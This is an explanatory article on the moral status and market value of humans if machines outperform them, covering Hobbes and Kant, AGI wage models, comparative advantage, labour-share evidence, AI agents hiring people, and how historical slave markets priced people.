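# The moral status and market value of human beings in a world of richer and more capable machines

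## What can it mean to ask what a human being is worth?

Economists, moral philosophers and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) are all interested in a hypothetical situation in which machines do every kind of work better than people do, and most of the world's wealth belongs to the machines or their owners. The question of what human beings would then be worth is partly about markets and partly about morality. The market question is what anyone would still pay for human work, or for human beings themselves if the law allowed their sale. The moral question is how much people would count, and whether the arrival of richer and more capable beings could make them count for less.

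Market value and moral status are easy to confuse because people use the word "worth" for both. They say that a surgeon is worth her salary and also that every human life is worth the same, and they rightly see no contradiction.

### Four senses of the word

The most familiar sense is the *wage*, what an employer pays to hire a person's work for a time. The *price of a person* is what a buyer would pay to own that person outright. It differs from a wage roughly as the price of a house differs from a month's rent. One can change without the other, since an owner might want a person for reasons other than work.

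A being has *moral status* if its interests count for its own sake and not only because of their use to others. Hurting a dog needs a justification because of what happens to the dog, whereas clipping a fingernail needs none. Philosophers use *full moral status* to mean the highest standing that people usually recognise, which all persons hold equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes its core as a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. The presumption normally holds even when killing one such being would save several others. It can give way, perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then there is something to regret. The word "full" may mislead, since the encyclopedia's entry *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* leaves open whether a still higher status is possible.

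The fourth sense is a person's power to secure good treatment, or *bargaining position*. It depends on the person's *outside option*, meaning what they get if the parties reach no agreement, and on what the others lose without one. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman, 2015) gives the example of a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour but has an empty day ahead of him. His outside option is to watch television, which he likes less than working. His wealthy neighbour knows this and offers him $6 an hour, take it or leave it, to move a sink. The job takes six hours, so the plumber would earn $36, and he would have accepted $25.

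The $6 reflects how little the plumber has to fall back on, which the neighbour has noticed, rather than the plumber's skill. But the neighbour also stands to lose something, because without the plumber the sink stays where it is or the neighbour pays someone else the going rate to move it. If a machine could move it for a dollar, the neighbour would lose little by doing without the plumber, who would still have little to fall back on.

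An infant shows how much a human being's worth can differ across the four senses. It earns nothing, though in a society that allowed such purchases, a buyer might pay something for the work it would do twenty years later. It has no bargaining position of its own, since it can neither make nor refuse an offer. Yet most people believe that it has full moral status, equal to an adult's. Philosophers have found this belief surprisingly hard to justify without extending the same status to most animals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, no existing theory has fully succeeded. Even someone who doubts the belief can see that moral status and earnings are distinct, because believing that infants have full moral status is consistent with saying that they earn nothing.

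Good treatment is also weak evidence of moral status. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might accustom them to cruelty towards human beings. That gives animals some protection, but for the sake of human beings. Similarly, if the owners of rich machines kept everyone else in comfort out of vanity or fear of riots, they would not be doing it for the sake of the people they kept.

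### Hobbes: the buyer sets the price

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's worth as his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". Worth in this sense depends on other people's needs and judgment, so it isn't fixed in the person. A good general commands a high price when war is near and a low one in peacetime, when an honest judge is worth more. Hobbes observed that most people rate themselves as highly as they can, but that the buyer determines their price.

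Hobbes wrote of the *use* of a man's power, so his "price" is closer to a fee for hire than to the price of a slave. By "power" he meant not just the ability to work but any present means of getting some future good, including strength, eloquence, riches, friends and a reputation for being dangerous. Someone who never worked again could therefore be worth a great deal in Hobbes's sense by owning the machines that did the work. (He added that the rich must be generous, since riches without liberality win no defenders and expose their owner to envy, "as a prey".) A person with no work to sell, and nothing else that others wanted or feared, would be worth close to nothing. Hobbes's single measure thus covers both wages and bargaining position, but not moral status.

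Hobbes was probably not making the moral claim that a modern reader hears. By "dignity" he meant the value that the state sets on a man, which it shows by giving him offices and titles. This was ordinary usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English word mostly meant rank until about 1830–1850, and had no stable use before then for an unearned worth of all persons. Hobbes was describing how people value one another, and he saw that they fight about it. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he remarked that every man wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and that when they don't, he tries to extort a higher value from them "as far as he dares", but only people who can do some damage are able to do this.

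Later writers did turn the description into a theory of justice. Athanasiou and colleagues call a tradition "Hobbesian" if it holds that how much regard others should show a person depends on that person's ability to advance or obstruct their interests. More capable machines would put this tradition under great strain, because most people might lose the ability to do either.

### Kant: price and dignity

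The classic alternative comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant imagined a community of rational beings living under laws they give themselves. He called it the realm of ends and wrote that everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent.

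In Kant's examples, skill and industry in labour have a *market price* because they serve general human needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an *affective price* because people enjoy them whether or not they need them. Keeping one's promises and helping others on principle have an inner worth that no price can express.

So Kant and Hobbes agree on the value of labour. If machines drove the market price of human skill down to nothing, Kant could accept this as a fact about markets and deny that anyone's dignity had shrunk, because dignity never rested on skill. The same goes for charm, so a comedian whom a machine could outdo would lose some affective price but no dignity.

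Kant bases dignity on autonomy, the capacity to give oneself moral laws and to live by them. He calls beings without reason things, which have worth only as means to somebody's ends, and rational beings persons, whom nobody may treat *merely* as means. A householder who hires a plumber does use him as a means to a repaired bathroom, but she does him no wrong as long as she also treats him as someone with ends of his own.

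Kant's argument also covers "every rational being", and he insisted that its principle couldn't come from anything peculiar to human nature. A machine with autonomy in his sense would have dignity as well. Nothing in the argument suggests that human beings would then have less of it. (The infant is the awkward case again, because it cannot yet give itself any law.)

Kant's readers disagree about what sort of thing he took dignity to be. Athanasiou and colleagues model it as a value that ranks absolutely above price, so that no quantity of priced goods could add up to it. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is better described as a status than as a value. Kant held that a person may act only on a principle that could serve as a law for everybody, and on Bader's reading, having dignity means being included in that "everybody". The dispute bears on whether dignity comes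 in degrees. If dignity is a quantity of value, one can at least ask whether some other being has more of it, a question that arises less readily if dignity is a matter of being included.

### An offer that pays and insults

Someone with a Hobbesian view of their own worth won't always do better in the market than someone with a Kantian view, as Athanasiou and colleagues show with a version of the *ultimatum game*. Two players have a dollar to divide. One, the proposer, names a split. If the other accepts it, each takes their share. Otherwise neither gets anything. In experiments people routinely turn down splits as lopsided as 70/30, although refusing costs them money.

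The paper leaves open why real people do this. It compares two imaginary respondents, a Hobbesian who takes any offer that leaves her better off and a Kantian who accepts some unequal offers as ordinary business. The Kantian refuses offers below a certain point because she takes them as a sign that the proposer no longer regards her as a moral equal.

Suppose, for illustration, that Kantians refuse anything under 30 cents, Hobbesians accept a single cent, and the proposer can't tell them apart. If one respondent in three is a Kantian, an offer of one cent succeeds two times out of three and earns the proposer 66 cents on average. An offer of 30 cents always succeeds and earns him 70. A proposer who cares only about money will therefore offer everybody 30 cents, and the Hobbesians will gain from the Kantians' self-respect. If only one respondent in four is a Kantian, the one-cent offer earns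 about 74 cents on average, so he will make everybody that insulting offer instead.

So Hobbesians have Hobbesian reasons to want real Kantians around, provided there are enough of them. Athanasiou and colleagues also argue that a whole community of Hobbesians would have reason to write a Kantian idea of dignity into law.

This clever result depends on the rule that a refusal costs the proposer his share of the dollar. If a machine will do the same job for a cent, he can ignore the refusal, and the Kantian keeps her dignity but gets no money. The paper also allows that a Kantian who needs the money to survive may sometimes accept an insulting offer, which lowers the share of people who refuse. If the loss of wages made many people desperate, the mechanism would weaken when they most needed it. Dignity and bargaining position are therefore separate questions that need separate answers. This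 doesn't count against Kant, who never said that dignity brings financial reward.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

The hypothesis of richer and more capable machines has two parts, one about ability and one about wealth. The first is that machines can do every kind of work better than any person. This goes a little beyond the usual definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough computing power. Machines that are better at a job are not necessarily cheaper, and how much people would still earn from work depends heavily on whether they are.

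A world of richer machines could take two forms. In one, the machines are property and make their owners rich. Everyone who offers a wage or a price is still a human being or a company that human beings own. The inequality may be enormous, but it is between people of the same moral status, and the hard questions are about those who own no machines. In the other, the machines hold wealth themselves and act for their own ends, whatever the law says about their title to it. The employer or buyer is then a machine, and today's billionaires could be among the poor. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing a century before Kant, thought that the last and best argument against an arrogant man was usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". The final words would be false if said to a machine, so a person would have to appeal to something other than a shared humanity, such as reason or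 the capacity to suffer.

The versions could be hard to tell apart in practice. A machine that manages its owner's fortune under a very general instruction is formally property, but it makes most of the decisions. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) notes that AI systems may act as tools, delegates or strategic actors, and may possibly have a welfare of their own. Ruan also warns against inferring value from prices in such an economy, because the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero while its benefit remains immense. Similarly, a wage near zero would show that substitutes for human work were plentiful, but the work might be as useful as ever.

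Ruan describes the evidence on how AI affects jobs as mixed. One study links AI exposure in Europe to employment growth before generative AI arrived, another finds that AI adoption reduced employment across US commuting zones, and a third finds only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years of chatbot use. These studies cover earlier systems, so they are a poor guide to the effects of newer ones. On machines that might act for their own sake, Ruan does not assume that any current system is conscious or has a welfare, but would revise the list of those who count morally if credible evidence of either appeared.

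## What would human work be paid if machines could do all of it?

If a machine can move a sink for a dollar, a plumber can't charge much more than that. If machines could do every job, the cost of running them would limit everyone's pay in the same way. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, models what this would do to wages and to the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In his model, people still earn wages after AGI arrives, and on average they earn more than people did before it, but the labour share shrinks towards zero.

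### Restrepo's model

Output in the model comes from many kinds of work, and either people or *compute* can do each kind. Compute means the computing resources available to run AI systems, measured in operations per second. For each kind of work, α is the amount of compute needed to do what one person does in the same time. If nobody knows how to automate the work, α is infinite. AGI, as Restrepo defines it, makes every α finite, though some may still be so large that automating the work isn't worthwhile. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

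Restrepo argues that compute can do physical jobs by controlling machinery, and that enough of it might make up for the missing human touch in jobs like therapy. He asks whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist if a system had the skills of the world's best therapists, knew her perfectly and never got tired. On this view, therapy just has a high α, meaning that it takes a lot of compute to replace a therapist's work.

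Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if, for the economy to keep growing, either the amount of that work must grow too or its price must rise without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Work is *supplementary* if its amount can stay fixed while everything else expands, without its price rising indefinitely. Arts and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges may be like this, and Restrepo says academic economics may be too. He proves that as compute grows, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may keep doing it too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

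A small invented economy shows what this does to wages. It has 100 people and two kinds of work, desk work and repairs. Its output is the square root of the amount of desk work multiplied by the amount of repairs, which makes both of them bottlenecks. A person can do one unit of either. A machine needs one unit of compute for a unit of desk work but four for a repair. (Physical jobs can be surprisingly hard for machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computation.)

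Before there are machines, half the people do each job, output is 50 and everyone earns 0.5. Then machines become able to do desk work, and the economy acquires 10,000 units of compute. All the people move to repairs, and output rises to the square root of 10,000 × 100, which is 1,000. One more person would add about 5 to output, so in a competitive market the wage is 5, ten times what it was. People's work is worth more because the extra desk work makes repairs more valuable, and only people can do repairs. Restrepo calls this relationship between compute and labour multiplicative.

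Finally the machines learn repairs as well. A person who does a repair now frees four units of compute, so the 100 people are equivalent to 400 extra units. Output is highest when half of the 10,400 units go to each job, which yields 2,600, or a quarter for each unit of compute. Output is now the sum of what compute and people contribute, ¼ × (10,000 + 400). One more person adds as much as four more units of compute, so the wage is 4 × ¼ = 1.

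| Stage | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Machines can do desk work only | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Machines can do both jobs | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| The same, with twice the compute | 5,100 | 1 | 2.0% |

The general formula is

W = A × CEU

where W is the wage and A is the output from one more unit of compute. CEU stands for *compute-equivalent units*, the compute needed to replicate a worker's skill in the most compute-hungry task that the worker can do. The formula gives the exact wage of people who do the same work as machines. People whose supplementary work the machines leave alone earn less than A × CEU, because at any higher wage it would pay to automate them.

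Wages stay above zero as long as compute is scarce, since every hour of human work frees some compute for another use. Restrepo argues that total wages are also at least as high as before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they could produce what their predecessors earned. If the wider economy were paying them less than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from everybody, so it must be paying them at least that much. In the invented economy, workers earn 1, compared with 0.5 before there were any machines.

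However, they were earning 5 just before the last step. Restrepo's guarantee compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, unlike today's. In *Discussion*, the published response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partial automation. Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall in their model when the supplies of capital and labour are fixed. Restrepo also shows that a worker's wage drops suddenly if compute is plentiful and a better algorithm automates the last task that only people could do. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate that task only once the wage has risen to the cost of replacing the worker, so the wage does not drop suddenly.

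The paper's title refers to a change in how much output falls when people stop working. If half the people in its invented economy stopped working, output would fall by 29% while only people could do repairs, but by 2% once machines could do them. The workers would still earn twice what their ancestors did, but they would have lost most of the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

### What a skill would earn

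Suppose that a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second rents for $2 an hour, a price invented for the example. A skill that takes 10¹⁵ operations per second to replicate could then earn at most $2 an hour. One that takes 10¹⁶ could earn up to $20, and one that takes 10¹⁸ could earn up to $2,000.

Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for most jobs. Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power as a guide, giving a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ in one place and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. If replicating a worker took as much compute as a whole brain, the ceiling could be anywhere from $2 to $2,000. It could also be much lower, because a program need not work the way a brain does. A computer adds two numbers in a single operation, whereas Korinek and Suh think a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions, so a person whose only skill was mental arithmetic would have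 a ceiling close to zero.

If the rent on compute fell to two cents, the $20 ceiling would fall to 20 cents, but the price of goods would fall too, because compute and labour make everything in Restrepo's model. How much the ceiling can buy depends on A, the output that a unit of compute produces, which settles at a constant above zero. When Restrepo also lets machines do scientific research, his equations imply that real wages keep rising, since better technology raises the output from every unit of compute and every hour of work. The labour share still goes to zero, because compute keeps growing while the population stays fixed.

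Once machines do every kind of bottleneck work, labour's share of income can't exceed the human share of all compute. If each of 8 billion people supplies 10¹⁶ operations per second, the human total is 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second.

| Machine compute (operations per second) | Human share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | about 99.999% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 10⁵⁴ | 0.000000000000000000000000008% |

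The smallest amount in the table, 10²¹, is Restrepo's figure for present capacity, based on a 2023 estimate, and the largest, 10⁵⁴, is an estimate of what might be possible in the very long run. Getting from 10²¹ to the halfway point would take a little over sixteen doublings, or about 33 years if compute doubled every two years. The uncertainty about the brain has a limited effect on these results. If each person counted for 10¹⁸, the halfway point would arrive fewer than seven doublings later, and the human share at 10⁵⁴ would still be negligible. The share falls because total output grows, so a worker's real wage could be the same at 10⁵⁴ as at the halfway point.

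Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow so reliably. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Even when a machine can do a job, it may cost far more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, it would make sense to employ people for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are reasons to expect a slow transition, but they don't undermine Restrepo's account of the end point unless compute stops growing altogether.

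### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect the labour share

Economists have long used David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage* to answer the fear that a more capable rival will leave people with nothing to do. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than its rival would, even if it is worse at everything.

In the invented economy, a machine with 100 units of compute can do 100 units of desk work or 25 repairs in an hour, while a person can do one unit of desk work or one repair. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up four units of desk work for each repair, and the person gives up only one. If the person sells a repair for three units of desk work, he gets three units instead of the one he could have produced in that hour, and the machine's owner gives up three units instead of four. Both gain from the exchange,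 provided that the machine or its owner would rather trade with him than take what he has.

Restrepo explains why people couldn't live well for long by selling repairs while machines specialised in desk work. As compute grew, the amount of desk work would keep rising while repairs stayed at 100, and an economy that needs both would soon put machines to work on repairs too. From then on, nobody would pay a person more than four units of desk work for a repair, however rich the economy became. Ricardo's principle still holds, because people do best to specialise in repairs, but it doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one side is vast, it produces both desk work and repairs and sets the prices.

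In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) adds that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. Under comparative advantage, people are better off trading than not trading, but they may still earn too little to eat.

Even the gain from trade depends on machines and people being able to work together easily. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI. Patel suggested that it would be hard to fit people into production designed for machines that think thousands of times faster and communicate in ways that people can't follow. Trammell agreed, and said that a person doing one tenth of a job might lower the speed or quality of the whole. In Restrepo's terms, if supervising a human repairer took one unit of compute, the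 repairer would save a net three units instead of four, and the wage would fall from 1 to 0.75. If it took four units, nobody would hire him. Restrepo's model leaves out the compute needed to work with people, so his conclusion that every skill keeps a positive wage is less secure.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett thinks wages could fall below *subsistence*, the least a human needs to stay alive. He guesses there is about a one in three chance of this within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

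His argument is about things that investment can't multiply, such as land. Before the Industrial Revolution, each extra worker on the same farmland added less to the harvest, and wages stayed close to subsistence. They couldn't stay below it for long, because workers starved and the survivors became scarce enough to earn more. AGI would remove this floor. Machines could keep multiplying as long as their work paid for their energy, and a machine might do a person's work on less energy than a person needs.

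Barnett models output as the product of labour (both people and machines), capital and land, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to one. Suppose land has a power of 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land. Each worker then has the same amount of capital as before but a thousandth of the land, and the wage falls by about half (1,000 to the power of −0.1 is about 0.5).

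The fall in wages is surprisingly small, and a doubling of productivity would cancel it. Barnett accepts that technology may offset the fall for many years, since AGI would also speed up research, but he denies that it can do so forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would end up about 10¹²⁹ times higher, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress runs out, nothing will offset the growing number of machines, and land and energy will still be limited. Wages could also crash much earlier if AGI systems multiplied faster than the factories and roads they need to be productive.

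Restrepo's model doesn't allow average wages to fall like this, because the workers in the zone without AGI could always go back to living as before. People whose skills take very little compute to replicate could still fall below subsistence. The average worker could do so only if the model included another scarce resource that people and machines both use, such as land. The workers in the zone would then have to outbid the data centres for it.

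A wage could become too low to live on even if it stayed the same in dollars. Suppose someone earns $20 an hour for ten hours a day and needs $40 a day for food and shelter. If machines' demand for land raised that cost to $240 a day, the person's daily pay of $200 would no longer cover it.

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He also says that the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise, but this is reassuring only for people who own some of those resources. Korinek and Suh are less optimistic. They simulated an economy in which a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of output and some tasks always remain for people. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after about 25.

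Barnett's argument is strong about the very long run, but it gives much less support to his estimate of a one-in-three chance within 20 years. That estimate depends on how quickly machines, buildings and technology grow relative to one another. He stresses that he is predicting wages, not living standards. People could live comfortably on dividends, government payments or charity, so their living standards would depend heavily on who owned the compute and whether the owners shared the proceeds.

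### When a falling labour share raises wages

A falling labour share can be good for workers. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so a worker who gets 50% of $130 an hour earns more than one who gets 60% of $100. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) studied a competitive economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output. They proved that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation raises output by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share.

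They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. The estimate for the United States is the most reliable because it uses 66 years of data, compared with about 26 for the other countries.

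There is some dispute about whether the labour share has fallen at all. Autor and Kausik cite official statistics showing that the American share dropped from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting might explain the decline, and cited a paper that finds no decline when the accounting stays the same. If that is right, a falling share can't have contributed to wage growth. Autor and Kausik also warn that the benefit to wages disappears when the share falls because companies have gained market power, since output then doesn't rise to compensate.

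Their estimates describe small changes from a labour share of about 60%, so we can't learn much from them about a share close to zero. In their model, for any fixed amount of capital per worker, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero. In Restrepo's model, wages don't fall to zero because output grows as fast as labour's share of it falls. Both papers therefore give reason not to judge workers' prospects by the labour share alone. The labour share is a better guide to inequality, because ownership of capital is very uneven, and to how much anyone would lose if people stopped working.

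### Work that people want from people

Restrepo's ceiling on wages depends on his assumption that enough compute can replace any human skill. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, and it's hard to see how any amount of compute could supply those. If customers pay partly because a human did the work, then α, the compute needed to replace that work, stays infinite, and the work's price can rise as people get richer.

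Imas calls this the *relational sector*, and he includes ordinary jobs in it as well as performances. Even if a machine did all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, patients might still pay extra to hear the news from a person. In one of his experiments, people offered real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more for it if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, their offers for the human print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. Fortune (2026) reported another of his examples, Starbucks's decision to roll back automation and hire more baristas. One company's strategy is weak evidence, but it shows that a firm with reason to cut labour costs can find human contact worth paying for.

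Services that only people could provide could protect the labour share, depending on how much of their income people would spend on them. If people always spent 10% of their income on these services, and all of that money went to the workers, the labour share could never fall below 10%. People who had all the machine-made goods they wanted might spend a far larger share.

Trammell thinks it more likely that the fraction will be tiny. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once machines made everything cheap, people would buy all the yurts and yogurt they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and spending on singers has remained negligible. The fraction could also shrink because people who want ever more capital will save more than people who enjoy human company, and if both live long enough, the savers will own most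 of the wealth. Imas sees no reason why machines that spent their own money would prefer human workers. Imas declines to make a forecast, since hardly anyone has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

Law and custom could also reserve some jobs for people, even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these *nostalgic jobs* and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough such jobs would keep labour scarce, and wages could go on growing. Korinek and Suh also calculated what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy lost little output at first, but eventually gave up almost all of the output it could have had. With full automation, a government could in principle use the extra output to pay everyone the same income and have plenty left over. Workers might still prefer the jobs, since a wage doesn't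 depend on a government's willingness to keep paying.

Such restrictions may not last. Korinek and Suh point out that it would be hard to defend leaving cases to human judges if machines were clearly fairer, and that a congregation might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one. Trammell told Patel that he expects the restrictions to be temporary, because societies that let AI govern more efficiently would probably outcompete the others. The desire for human contact seems a firmer basis for wages than legal protection, because nobody has to enforce it.

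### The evidence so far

Restrepo's theory is about machines that can do everything, so current data can't test it directly. But the data can show whether employers have begun to treat human skill as easy to replace.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 workers on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. These workers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Each worker has a profile with a description, a work history, ratings from earlier clients and an hourly rate. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn the text into numbers, then predicted how many contracts each worker would win in each quarter. They calculated how much of the prediction came from information about the worker's skill and experience and how much from the hourly rate.

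They then compared these contributions before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to see whether the contributions had changed more in jobs that AI could help with. On their measure of exposure, which runs from 0 to 1, legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02.

In the most exposed jobs, the number of contracts fell by about 7% relative to jobs with no exposure. The importance of skill and experience fell by 7.8%, and the importance of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, both changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%, and demand in exposed jobs had clearly shifted towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients may be coming to see freelancers as interchangeable, perhaps because AI lets less skilled workers produce similar results.

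One would expect this if machines were becoming a substitute for skill, although the clients in the study were still hiring people. The study has some weaknesses. Siddiq and Zhang saw the profiles and hourly rates only as they were in March 2026, and they couldn't include anyone who had closed their account. The importance of price had also begun to change slightly before ChatGPT appeared. And because they measured the number of contracts and workers' advertised rates, the study doesn't show whether anyone's pay fell.

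The best evidence on ordinary employment comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

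The 19% is a comparison between two groups, so some of it could reflect young people who found work in less exposed occupations instead. Imas doubted that AI had affected employment much. He told Patel in June 2026 that any effect was hard to see in an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, even in software engineering, though he allowed that the hiring of junior developers might be slightly below its earlier trend. Workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, so their employment could fall a long way without much effect on the national figures.

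## What price would a person fetch if people could be bought?

Someone who bought a person would get all of that person's time for life and could resell them, whereas an employer who pays a wage gets only some of their time. No country's law allows such a sale today, and whether one could ever be legitimate is a separate question from what the price would be. The evidence on price comes from people who hire themselves out, past slave markets and economic theory.

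### What AI agents offer to hire people

In February 2026 two programmers launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can hire people for jobs that need a body. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Most listings offered a fixed fee for a task, so the median offer of $25 per worker is not an hourly wage. More than a third of the offers were under $10, and apart from two joke listings at about a million dollars, none exceeded $1,000.

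The median listing had 29 applicants. One account that presented itself as an AI offered $90 for the design of a robot body, and 31 people applied. But few of the jobs seem to have gone ahead. Posters had marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling a place. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, because some sought hundreds of workers. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many places were filled, but even the higher count, 295, is about 2% of the total.

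Most of the offers probably came from people, so $25 cannot be treated as the price that machines put on human help. About a third of the listings came through software channels and the rest through the ordinary website. A person can post through a software channel and a bot can operate a website, so the route does not show who made an offer. The site's labels do not help either, because they described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who used the software channels. The listings were also only offers, made in the first two weeks of a heavily publicised website.

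Later figures show the same surplus of workers. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reported in March that more than 590,000 people had registered and 11,300 listings were active, or about one listing for every 52 people. A co-founder said that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. A Wired journalist who cut his rate to $5 an hour still got little response.

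YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from a 31 May snapshot, 404 of which their posters had already cancelled. Of the 779, 676 were labelled as human and only 72 as agent or bot, with those 72 coming from 20 display names. Three quarters of the agent-labelled listings involved physical tasks, compared with 45% of the human-labelled ones. We would expect this if a body is the main thing agents lack, but the labels are unverified and a single category of fieldwork made up much of the agent group. Two rival websites had one listing between them.

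RentAHuman's founders are more hopeful. On the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, they predict that AI will create demand for more human work. That could still happen, but so far very few machines have hired any of the great many people who have offered themselves.

### How slave markets priced people

The buyer of a machine wants to know what it will earn over its lifetime after running costs. Slaveholders in the American South made the same calculation about people. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer reconstructed it in 1958 to answer the historian Ulrich Phillips, who had argued that rising slave prices showed that slavery was unprofitable.

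*The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch, 2018) describes how economists estimated the annual return on the price of an enslaved person over that person's expected life. They estimated how much cotton a field hand produced, what it sold for, and what the owner spent on land, food, clothing, medical care and overseers. For women they added the value of children, who also belonged to the mother's owner. The return was between 4.5% and 6.5% for a man on typical land, over 10% on the best land, and 7% to 8% for a woman. Other investments paid 6% to 8% or less, so slavery was about as profitable as the alternatives. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman made similar calculations in *Time on the Cross* (1974), which set off a fierce argument about how such calculations were used and misused. The finding that slavery was profitable has survived, and Sutch's best guess for the average return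 is 6% to 8%.

The same reasoning can be run the other way, from a rate of return to a price. If a person produces the same amount every year, the most that a buyer would pay for the work is

V = (y − k) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ) ÷ r

where y is the yearly value of what the person produces, k is the yearly cost of the person's keep, r is the interest rate and T is the number of working years. The part after (y − k) turns a stream of future dollars into a sum today. At 5% interest, a dollar a year for 30 years is worth $15.37 now, because a buyer could put $15.37 in the bank and draw out a dollar every year until it was gone.

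| Yearly product | Yearly keep | Yearly surplus | Price (5% interest, 30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | about $384,000 |
| $16,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | about $15,400 |
| $14,000 | $15,000 | −$1,000 | about −$15,400 |

Historical prices fit this logic well. According to the economic historians Williamson and Cain, healthy young men fetched the most, because they could do the heaviest work and had many working years ahead. Young children were cheap, since for years they cost more than they produced. Buyers paid 55% extra for a blacksmith, 20% extra for a cook, and 60% less for someone known to run away. Some old and infirm people had a "negative" price, because their keep could cost more than their work was worth.

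Sutch's *Slave Prices and Values* puts the average price of a slave at $377 in 1850 and $778 in 1860. Phillips's figures give a price of $1,800 for a prime male field hand in New Orleans by 1860, though two later series put it nearer $1,500. In 1850, $400 was roughly the price of a house. These sums are hard to translate into today's money. Williamson and Cain calculate that $400 in 1850 corresponds to about $14,000 in 2020 when adjusted only for consumer prices, $114,000 when compared with unskilled wages, and nearly $240,000 when compared with income per head.

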